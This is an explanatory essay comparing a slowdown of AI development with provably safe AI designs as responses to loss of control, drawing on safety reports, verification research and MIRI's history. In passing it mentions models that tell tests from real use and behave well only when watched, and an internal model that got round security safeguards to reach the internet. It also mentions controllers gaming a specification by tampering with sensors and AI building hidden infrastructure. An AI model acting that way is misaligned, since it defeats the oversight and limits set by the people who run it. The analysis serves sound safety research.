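# Slowing AI Development or Continuing to Seek Provably Safe Designs

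## The two responses and how they relate

Slowing AI development and searching for provably safe designs are two responses to the danger that people will permanently lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A slowdown would make AI systems gain capability more slowly. A provably safe design would come with a mathematical argument, which others can check, that the system will stay within stated limits. A government or a company can pursue both, either or neither, though advocates sometimes present them as rival policies. Which mix makes sense depends heavily on how likely the search for provably safe designs is to succeed.

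### Loss of control and the shared premise

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Irreversibility is the most important part of this definition. A customer-service chatbot that insults people is misbehaving, but its owner can switch it off. Loss-of-control risk is the chance that advanced systems act against human intentions in a way people cannot reverse. According to the report, this can happen only if a system has the capability to undermine oversight and a propensity to use it, and someone deploys it with enough access to do harm.

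Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low to enable loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most of the components that loss of control would require only weakly plausible, but supports continuing to monitor them. At least one event since February gives more cause for concern. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI could still stop the work, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense. But it weakens one reason for reassurance,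 which was that as of February researchers had seen such behaviour mainly in rudimentary forms in the laboratory.

Both responses start from the premise that AI capability is growing faster than the ability to assure safety. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) state on behalf of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than anyone's ability to measure and manage the risks. One reason is that testing a model before release has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until the model is in use.

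Supporters of both responses accept this picture. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which calls for proofs, says that extensive work on the problem has yet to yield convincing solutions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which calls for a worldwide halt, describes a field on course to build systems far beyond human ability while barely understanding how they work. The two sides disagree about which of the two rates to change.

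### Kinds of slowdown

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI capability growth, up to a full stop. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses the phrase for three things: lowering the speed of AI progress in general, as would happen if funding fell; moving people and money from riskier work to other work; and halting a category of work until strong confidence in its safety is possible. The third includes a safety requirement, which is one reason the two responses are hard to separate.

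A moratorium is a general stop on a stated class of AI development, such as training models above a certain size. It lasts for a fixed term or until developers meet a lifting condition, which is what they must show before work may resume. A capability-threshold halt lets development continue until a system reaches, or may have reached, a stated level of dangerous capability. A fixed-term moratorium is like closing a mountain road from November to April, while a threshold halt is like closing it once the snow passes a marked depth. A threshold halt restricts development less while systems remain below the threshold, but it works only if someone can measure their capabilities correctly, and models that behave differently when tested make those measurements less reliable.

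### Proof and evidence

Provably safe design means building an AI system with a checkable mathematical argument that it meets a stated safety requirement under stated assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for the research programme that pursues this. In their scheme, a verifier checks the system against a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The guarantee can be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

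Most safety work on today's leading systems instead involves training a model to behave well, testing it, and monitoring it once it is in use. Testing includes red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. All this produces evidence about how a system has behaved so far. If red-teamers find no failures, the system may still have some. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

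They also consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. They say this shows that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. The inference is weaker than it sounds, because a car that averaged exactly one failure per million miles would still have about a 37 percent chance of finishing the run without one. The conclusion also applies to later driving only if conditions stay the same, and human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. The worst case for AI is a system that recognises the test and behaves well only during it, which more testing of the same sort does little to rule out.

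Empirical work is still useful. Casper and Mindermann report that developers have made their models' safeguards much harder to break, though skilled attackers still break them consistently. The history of bridge building, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite for their position, supports it only in part. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures. Engineers achieved this through theory, safety margins and inspection, mostly without a formal proof for each bridge. The example is therefore a stronger argument for understanding AI systems better than for accepting only proof.

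### Four combinations

Halting AI development and searching for provably safe designs do not depend on each other, so a person can support both, either one alone, or neither.

One response is to **develop without proof**, as the leading companies do in practice. This is compatible with some slowing down. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, Business Standard reports. The company wants the extra weeks to improve security, alignment and monitoring. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), it will extend the delay if progress on security by January does not satisfy it, and smaller-scale research continues meanwhile. The condition for going ahead is therefore empirical improvement. Anthropic also set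 a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, and OpenAI proposed that developers put safeguards in place before their systems cross successive thresholds of intelligence. One argument for this approach, which Grace lists among opinions she has heard, is that safety research goes best just before the risky systems exist, when researchers can study something close to them.

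**Develop while seeking proof.** Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems with safety guarantees could stay competitive with systems that lack them. If they are right, nobody has to stop development to be safe. But they also want to require developers to show that systems above some threshold of risk or capability are safe. As long as no developer can do this, the requirement works much like a halt at a capability threshold, so their position is closer to supporting a halt than it first appears.

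**Halt while seeking proof.** Barnett and Scher, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the world to be able to stop the development and deployment of frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. A proof would presumably meet that standard, but something less might too. They concede that a halt is hard to implement, delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Safety work would still have to be done during the halt.

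**Halt without expecting proof.** It is hard to find anyone who holds this view in pure form. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares probably come closest. According to Adler's review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, people predictably will not be able to control it. This leaves open whether different methods could allow control, so it falls short of a claim that safety is impossible.

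### What delay does to the danger

A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. For an old boiler that has survived the winter so far, the hazard is the chance that it bursts this month. A hazard of one percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year, as Gan (2026) works out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* using an economic model of AI pacing.

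State hazard is the danger of having AI systems of a given capability in use. It grows with time, just as each extra week of driving on worn tyres adds some risk. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system, and it grows with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Similarly, the first dose of a new medicine carries a risk of a severe allergic reaction, and waiting a month to take it doesn't make it safer unless someone uses the month to test for the allergy or have adrenaline ready.

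The distinction between state and step risk appears to go back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a short reference entry, treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, in which case waiting adds no danger from AI itself. Gan counts both kinds. In Gan's account, slower development spreads the same steps over more months, which leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard from the models already in use. A pause in training removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard keeps accruing unless the pause also covers deployment, as Barnett and Scher want. Delay makes later steps safer only through the work safety researchers do in that time, and Gan observes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of their work provides.

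### What a low chance of success can mean

The probability of success is the chance that the safety project delivers a usable method before anyone builds dangerous systems. People who call it low may mean different things.

They may mean "low" as a description of results so far. Casper and Mindermann write that quantitative verification cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems with current models and methods, though continued work may lead to practical techniques. A poor record is some evidence about the future, but it does not show how much more work the problem needs or whether anyone has tried very hard.

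They may mean that the project is unlikely to succeed before a deadline. Barnett and Scher think the required understanding could take decades of dedicated research, and that AI systems smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. If both forecasts are right, the project will probably miss that deadline even if it would have succeeded eventually. In this case a halt helps the safety project most, because a later deadline makes success more likely.

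Or they may mean low in principle, so that no amount of research would produce the proof. Grace allows for this when she says that halting work until it is safe might permanently end some systems, if they were intrinsically unsafe. She does not argue that this is true of any actual system. If no proof were possible, extra time would not help the search. A moratorium that could be lifted only with a proof would become a permanent ban, and a developer who kept building while looking for a proof would in effect be building without one.

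### The question

Which response leaves people better off depends on the chance of success, how much people lose by waiting, and the chance that a halt holds.

Waiting prolongs exposure to any state hazard and delays the benefits of AI. Grace points out that reaching a much better future a little later may be fine for posterity, but some people alive now would die before it came.

People disagree about whether a halt would hold. Constantin reports in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) that, at the November 2026 panel, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training, and the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak described a ban on AI training as "an exhaustive surveillance state". Grace objects to treating such matters as all or nothing, because a rule can stop some dangerous projects without stopping all of them, and a halt can last a while even if it can't last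 forever.

How long a halt lasts also affects a safety project's chance of success. A halt that holds for decades gives a slow project time to finish. If the halt collapses after a year, the project gets only about a year, and developers who kept to the halt may have lost ground to those who did not.

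## What a proof of safety would establish

A mathematical proof is about formal objects such as numbers and computer programs. The verifier in guaranteed safe AI therefore needs mathematical descriptions of how the system's surroundings behave (the world model) and of what counts as safe (the safety specification).

### The three parts and their levels

The calculation represents the AI system as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action the system might take next, based on everything it has observed and done so far. A thermostat has a very simple policy, which is to turn on the heating if the room is below 19 degrees.

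The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and gives the possible results with their probabilities. Where the modellers don't know the exact probabilities, it can give a range, such as a 40 to 60 percent chance of heads for a coin that may be bent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the model lists the ways the person might behave, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them.

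The safety specification takes a policy and a world model and gives a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the system stays within its limits. People have to decide how high that number must be, ideally through some collective process. The verifier calculates the number or a bound on it, and issues a certificate if the result is high enough. The certificate means that if the world behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the system will meet the specification with at least this probability.

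Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. In the table, a black box is a system whose inner workings people cannot interpret.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
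| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models formally verified against physical laws | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated attacks guided by the system's responses |
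| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Testing that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where trouble is likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered when testing stops |
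| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. Testing that would eventually cover every input is little help to a regulator who has to decide before it finishes. The three parts can be at different levels. A system can also combine world models of different levels, such as rigorous models of its own sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

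### An insulin pump

Suppose a pump reads a diabetic person's blood glucose every half hour and decides how much insulin to give. The model and its numbers are illustrative and much too simple for a real patient. For example, insulin in the model finishes acting within thirty minutes, while real insulin acts over several hours.

The world model is one equation, with glucose in milligrams per decilitre and the dose in units of insulin:

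next glucose = current glucose + 10 − 50 × dose + *d*

The liver adds 10 every half hour, and each unit of insulin takes away 50. The term *d* stands for food and exercise. The model assumes that the chance of *d* falling outside the range −10 to +40 in any half hour is at most 1 in 5,000, and that the sensor reading is always within 15 of the true value.

The specification is that if glucose starts between 70 and 180, it stays in that range for 24 hours with a probability of at least 99 percent.

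Suppose an AI system has learned from patient data to dose as follows. If the reading is above 110, it subtracts 110 from the reading, divides by 50 and gives that many units. Otherwise it gives nothing. The verifier has two cases to check, and in both it starts by assuming that *d* stays within its usual limits:

- **The reading is above 110.** Putting the dose into the equation gives a next value of 120, minus the sensor error, plus *d*. The lowest possible result is 120 − 15 − 10 = 95, and the highest is 120 + 15 + 40 = 175.
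- **The reading is 110 or less.** The true value is then at most 125, so the next value is at most 125 + 10 + 40 = 175. Glucose cannot fall either, because the 10 from the liver makes up for the largest drop from exercise.

So if glucose is in range now, it will be in range half an hour later, unless *d* goes outside its limits. A day has 48 half hours, so the chance that *d* does so during the day is at most 48 in 5,000, or 0.96 percent. The pump therefore meets the specification with a probability of at least 99.04 percent, which is enough to pass.

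A patient could check this proof by hand, so the verifier is at Level 10. The specification is at Level 3, and so is the world model if doctors have audited it.

A large neural network would be much harder to analyse than this dosing rule, but the verifier could check each dose the network proposes instead of analysing the network. At a reading of 160, every dose from 0.9 to 1.5 units keeps the next value in range even in the worst case the model allows, and the pump would block any dose that fails the check. Dalrymple and colleagues can therefore say that their approach works even if the AI system remains uninterpretable.

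If the sensor fails and reads 180 when the patient's glucose is 100, the pump gives 1.4 units. Half an hour later, glucose is about 40, which is low enough to make some people lose consciousness. If the sensor is stuck, the pump then gives the same dose again. The proof is still correct, but it assumed a sensor error of at most 15, and the error here was 80.

A big dinner can also push the patient's glucose out of range, for example by raising it from 120 to about 220 in half an hour. The model allows for a rise like this at most about once in 104 days. If the patient eats such a dinner every week, glucose leaves the range on at least one day in seven, so it stays in range on at most about 86 percent of days instead of 99 percent.

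Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for doubts about the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification within the model, then it meets the specification in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε for the pump is one in a thousand, the model holds for a whole day with a probability of about 95 percent, and the pump's guarantee drops from 99 percent to about 94. Over a year, the guaranteed probability falls almost to zero. This bound is pessimistic, since a wrong model won't always hurt the patient. But someone has to estimate ε from experience with real sensors and patients, so the guarantee still depends partly on the kind of evidence that proof was supposed to improve on.

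They also recommend checking the model while the system runs and having a backup ready. An insulin pump with two glucose sensors could do this. If each sensor reads within 15 of the true level, their readings can never differ by more than 30, so readings of 100 and 180 immediately show that an assumption has failed. The pump could then sound an alarm and switch to a cautious fixed rate. It could not stop permanently, because the patient needs insulin. The check might also miss a failure that affects both sensors in the same way at once.

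### The case for proof as the only path

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, make a bolder claim than most supporters of formal methods. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is probably the only way to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Their argument has five premises:

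1. Some advanced AI systems will be adversaries, because they are malicious or because malicious people control them.
2. If a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
3. A powerful enough AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. Beliefs and evidence about safety can't replace proof, because an adversary can manipulate them.
5. Nobody can prove a false statement, however intelligent they are, and checking a finished proof is cheap and reliable.

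They conclude that people need technology for which safety proofs exist.

The claim that there will be adversaries is easy to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an anonymous hacker who altered an open-source chatbot and gave it the goal of destroying humanity, though the chatbot was not capable of much.

The claim that a missing proof implies a flaw comes from Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from them. A computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could settle any question about its behaviour by checking them all. This reasoning is sound for a formal description of a computer, but the shortest proof may be far too long to find. A memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers' failure to find a proof therefore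 doesn't show that the system has a flaw. A proof about the description also doesn't guarantee that the physical machine is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

A system can also have a flaw that nobody can find. Every computer with a password has a flaw, because an intruder who guesses the password gets in, but nobody will guess a long random one. Much of modern cryptography relies on this sort of difficulty. The third premise is therefore a forecast about how good AI systems will become at finding flaws, and although it may well be right, no theorem supports it.

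The premise about manipulated evidence also creates a problem for proof, because an adversary who can fake evidence can fake a sensor reading, and the pump's proof fails if the reading is wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors as an unsolved problem, and suggest comparing several sensors and building hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when someone tampers with it. This would help by leaving fewer and simpler components to trust, but people would still need evidence that those components work.

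The last premise is the strongest. Checking a proof takes far less skill than finding one, just as checking a finished sudoku takes far less skill than solving it. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a program of about 300 lines that can check proofs covering practically all of mathematics. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust write both a piece of software and the proof that it meets its specification. They would only need to understand the specification and the checker. Most of the deployed software would be ordinary verified code that carries out methods AI discovered, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify easily.

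Even if all five premises are true, they show only that proof is the one route with a guarantee. Calling it the only path also requires assuming that nothing less than a guarantee is good enough. That assumption is plausible if the adversary searches every system for its weakest point, but less so if several imperfect protections together make a disaster very unlikely. In their 2024 paper with Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro support a mixture of inexpensive tests and ambitious proofs, with several layers of defence.

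### Harm is hard to specify

A glucose range is easy to specify, but a rule such as "don't harm humans" is much harder. A valid proof that a system follows the wrong rule could be worse than no proof if it makes people stop worrying.

As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. This definition fits the pump with the faulty sensor. Glucose fell to 40, the default is the normal range, and a dose of zero would have left it at about 110. The definition is harder to apply if a chatbot advises someone to leave her job, and she is miserable for a year and then glad she left. Whether the advice harmed her depends on when the outcome is judged, what would have happened if she had stayed, and what level of happiness counts as the default. Dalrymple and colleagues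 admit that covering all of this in a complex world model would be very hard.

A common shortcut is to specify something measurable that usually goes along with what people want. This is risky when a capable system searches for ways to satisfy the specification. If the pump's specification set a target for the sensor reading instead of the patient's glucose, a controller could meet it by interfering with the sensor.

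Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed critique of these proposals. Dickson observes that formal verification works by deduction from fully specified rules, which the real world seldom fits. One of his examples is misinformation. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people badly, and he asks whether a specification should count it as misinformation or as fact.

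Supporters of proof propose to start with rules that are easy to state. Tegmark and Omohundro say that provable safety can achieve a lot through cybersecurity alone, where a specification might be that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add the examples of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted places. They also point out that most approaches to AI safety require someone to define good behaviour formally, so the difficulty of doing so isn't unique to their approach.

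I think this reply succeeds for security but falls short for loss of control. A commenter in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains why, using database software as an example. One can prove that a program does what its author wants, even under attack. But to prove that the program never sends an innocent-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database, one would need a description of everything the program might affect and every way it could go wrong. One could instead specify that the program affects nothing outside itself, but then it would be of little use.

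Another commenter notes that an AI system could avoid the protected infrastructure and build its own somewhere hidden. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem, and says his designs for a safe end state require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. Getting every country and company to use it would take much of the cooperation and enforcement that a worldwide halt would need.

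### No model covers an open world

Dickson also argues that even a good specification would not help much, because nobody can model the relevant parts of the world accurately enough. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the lander's software and obtained a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make it fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't crash the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for around 20 percent of the risk, so eliminating every bug would still leave around 80 percent of it.

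Safety is harder to prove in biology. Dickson says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

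Omohundro, one of the defenders, replies that one doesn't always have to simulate a system to prove things about it. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can move from its resting point, however long it bounces. He is right, and this explains how a proof about a complicated system can be short. But another commenter doubts that anyone will find such shortcuts for a mind built from neural networks, and so far that doubt seems reasonable.

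Omohundro's reply about DNA is more convincing. He proposes that a committee or public authority approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and that the proof show the machine makes only signed sequences. The proof wouldn't have to show which sequences are harmless, so it would require a model of the signature check, which is much easier to model than the body. But if the committee approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine would make it, and the proof would still be valid.

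Omohundro also compares AI with bridges, which rarely fall down and which engineers design using well-tested rules. Software could prove that a new design follows the rules. A critic in the same discussion replies that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that followed every rule. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and he wants new ones that would.

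One answer Dalrymple and colleagues give to the general objection is that an AI system dangerous enough to take control would have to make complicated plans that reliably work, so accurate models of the world must be possible. But such a system needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way things could go wrong. The system's model of the world might also be too opaque for anyone to audit.

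They also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write one down. Doctors can look at the pump's equation and object that people eat large dinners, which they couldn't do if the assumption were buried in training data. But making assumptions explicit doesn't show that they will be accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

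Some researchers hope to correct the model as the system runs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep learning about their surroundings while building a simplified symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. Earlier work has produced learned models whose error researchers can measure. After a few weeks, the pump could learn that the patient eats a big dinner every Friday. Continued learning would help less with the first such dinner, or with a rare event that causes harm before the system has learned anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority, but says they are still hard to build.

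Someone would still have to check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. A manufacturer might have used the wrong part, or someone might have added a back door. Dickson expects that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspections, and that leading AI companies would probably not agree to them. Tegmark and Omohundro want manufacturing records and hardware that is easy to inspect. Both measures are sensible, but they would take a lot of work beyond the proof.

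### What the impossibility results rule out

The forum post *The Verification Gap* correctly argues, citing Rice's theorem among other results, that universal verification of AI safety is impossible. This does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe, though some writers think mathematics has already settled the matter against proof.

Rice's theorem covers properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program ever sends a launch command to a missile. They could take any harmless program and add an instruction at the end to send the command. The new program would send it exactly when the original finishes. So the test would also determine, for every program,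 whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, and the proof for the pump's dosing rule took a few lines. The theorem also allows a verifier that is incomplete, meaning that it approves a program only when given a valid proof and rejects everything else, including some safe programs. Omohundro says that engineers don't need to verify software in general, because they can design their own systems so that a proof is possible.

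*The Verification Gap* also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which has a similar limit. In any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, some true statements have no proof. The theorem gives no reason to think that the safety of a well-designed AI system cannot be proved.

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. Here he relies mainly on other people's judgements. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, "very much" doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would keep close to its original goal, except for an imaginary AGI that needs an impossible amount of computing power. He adds that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. Yampolskiy also quotes a passage that says, as an intuition, that nobody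 can prove anything interesting about an extremely complex system. Experienced researchers' doubts are some evidence for his claim, but they don't prove it. The worry about physics is a case of the broader objection that a safety proof depends on an accurate model of the world, and new physics seems less of a danger than ordinary events the model leaves out.

Proofs of safety may also be hard to find. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof, part of ongoing work, that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. For such problems, checking a proposed answer is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case. Many practical cases are still manageable. Tegmark and Omohundro note that chip designers have routinely used software that solves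 NP-complete problems since about 2000. Nobody yet knows whether proving the safety of a powerful general AI system would be one of the manageable cases.

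## The record and prospects of provably safe design

Whether the search for provably safe designs succeeds depends on whether people can prove important facts about real computer systems, do the same for general-purpose AI, and do so before dangerous systems exist. People have proved important facts about small programs, but nobody is close to doing so for general-purpose AI. The time available may be short, though the cost of writing proofs has fallen sharply since 2025.

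### Proofs about real software

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of a computer's hardware, so a flaw in it can compromise everything else on the machine. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4's code does what its specification requires. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, seL4 then had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code it covered.

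Published figures for the effort differ because they cover different work. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives 11 person-years for the proof alone, excluding reusable tools. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification at about 20 person-years, and Trustworthy Systems counts about 25 for the whole project, including design and programming. The group thought it could do the job again in less than 10. CompCert, a verified program that translates C into machine code, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

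Testing and student projects found 16 bugs in seL4's C code before the team began verifying it in earnest, and verification then uncovered another 144. In 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone that ran seL4, and Heiser reports that none succeeded. The bug count is better evidence than the drone test, because hackers at a conference have only a few days.

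Heiser says the guarantee assumes that the hardware and some code outside the proof work correctly. It doesn't rule out leaks through the timing of operations, and it applies only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, while most phones and laptops have several. Work on a version for several cores was still in progress in March 2026, about seventeen years after the first proof.

Larger programs are much harder to verify. Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and that a conventional kernel is typically about a thousand times larger than one like seL4. If the specification grew in proportion, verifying a conventional kernel by the same methods would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Splitting it into a thousand independent parts would reduce this to about 11,000 person-years. Heiser calls reductions of this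 kind highly optimistic, because the specifications of the parts would almost certainly add up to more than the original.

Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. When the seL4 team changed less than 5 percent of the code in a way that affected many other parts, repairing the proof took about a person-year. AI developers change their models far more than that from one version to the next.

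### Neural networks and the gap in scale

Proofs about neural networks usually concern much simpler properties than those the seL4 team proved. A typical proof would show that a network labeling a picture as a stop sign will still do so if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. Even this is difficult because of the number of cases involved. In one common kind of network, each artificial neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. If the changes to the picture could switch 30 neurons either way, there are up to about a billion combinations to consider. Verification programs avoid checking them all by calculating upper and lower limits for each neuron's value, but these limits tend to get looser from layer to layer until they are too loose to prove anything.

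According to Longterm Wiki, an unrefereed online reference, the largest networks verified in a 2024 competition had about a million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while frontier models have more than a trillion. By these rough figures, frontier models are about a million times as large.

The gap in what people have proved may matter more. A proof about pixels covers only the relation between a network's input and its output. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) points out that this is enough for some useful properties but not for any kind of physical safety, which also requires a model of the network's surroundings. Verifying a trillion-parameter model against small changes in its input would not show whether it would help someone attack a power station.

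But a developer may be able to check each of a network's actions instead of verifying the network itself, as with the insulin pump. Dalrymple describes one design that adds a simple backup controller. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. For example, a self-driving car could change lanes only if a simple braking program could still stop it safely from the new position.

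A backup works well for a car because stopping is usually safe and engineers understand braking. It is much less clear what the backup would be for a general-purpose assistant that writes software, sends emails and gives advice. Stopping the assistant doesn't undo an email it has already sent. Specifying harm and modelling an open world therefore remain difficult even if the size of the network doesn't matter. These difficulties are the main reason to doubt that success with kernels and controllers will carry over to general systems.

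### A project that judged its own chances low

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, spent most of its first 24 years on the technical problem of building AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. Much of that work was a search for exact mathematical accounts of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Researchers hoped to use these accounts to design agents that reliably pursue the goals people intend.

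One of the problems concerned AI systems that design their own successors. A system that acts only when it can prove the action is safe must prove that a successor's reasoning is sound before switching it on. But if the successor uses the same rules of proof, the system would have to prove that its own rules are sound, which Gödel's work implies a consistent system of this kind can't do. Researchers found partial workarounds, but these fell far short of a design for a safe machine.

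In January 2024, MIRI (2024) said it thought the field very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as the new top priority. The institute had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI research for a very long time. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that its research and that of the wider field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". A member of MIRI's communications team said in an EA Forum thread by Roko that the institute still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

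MIRI's verdict carries some weight because organisations rarely say publicly that their main project will probably fail. MIRI had strong incentives to say the opposite, since donors had paid for the research and its staff had built careers on it. Its staff also knew the problems in detail.

There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on MIRI's pessimism. MIRI had long been more pessimistic about AI than most researchers, so its view is not an independent reading of the evidence. It worked mostly on what a safe agent would be, while Dalrymple and colleagues want to put a verified gatekeeper around systems that other people build, an approach that could succeed even though MIRI's did not. MIRI's complaint was about speed, and it wants a halt long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward", which would make little sense if it thought no such path existed.

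### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI so far is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA gives the programme's budget as £59 million in *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme and ran it at first. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

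Dalrymple's original plan had three parts. Researchers would build a language and software for writing world models, safety specifications and proofs. A single organisation would receive £18 million to adapt frontier AI to help write the models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could approve. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials. By the end, ARIA wanted to show convincingly that an AI tool could be more effective and more robust than existing methods in at least one narrow domain. Even if the plan had fully succeeded, general-purpose systems would have remained for later work.

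Dalrymple also hoped that the plan's success would help build a worldwide scientific consensus that people could make advanced AI safe in under 15 years while using frontier models only inside systems with safety guarantees. Rival governments and companies might then agree to this restriction, provided that in the meantime the systems delivered more than 5 percent of the value unrestricted AI could bring.

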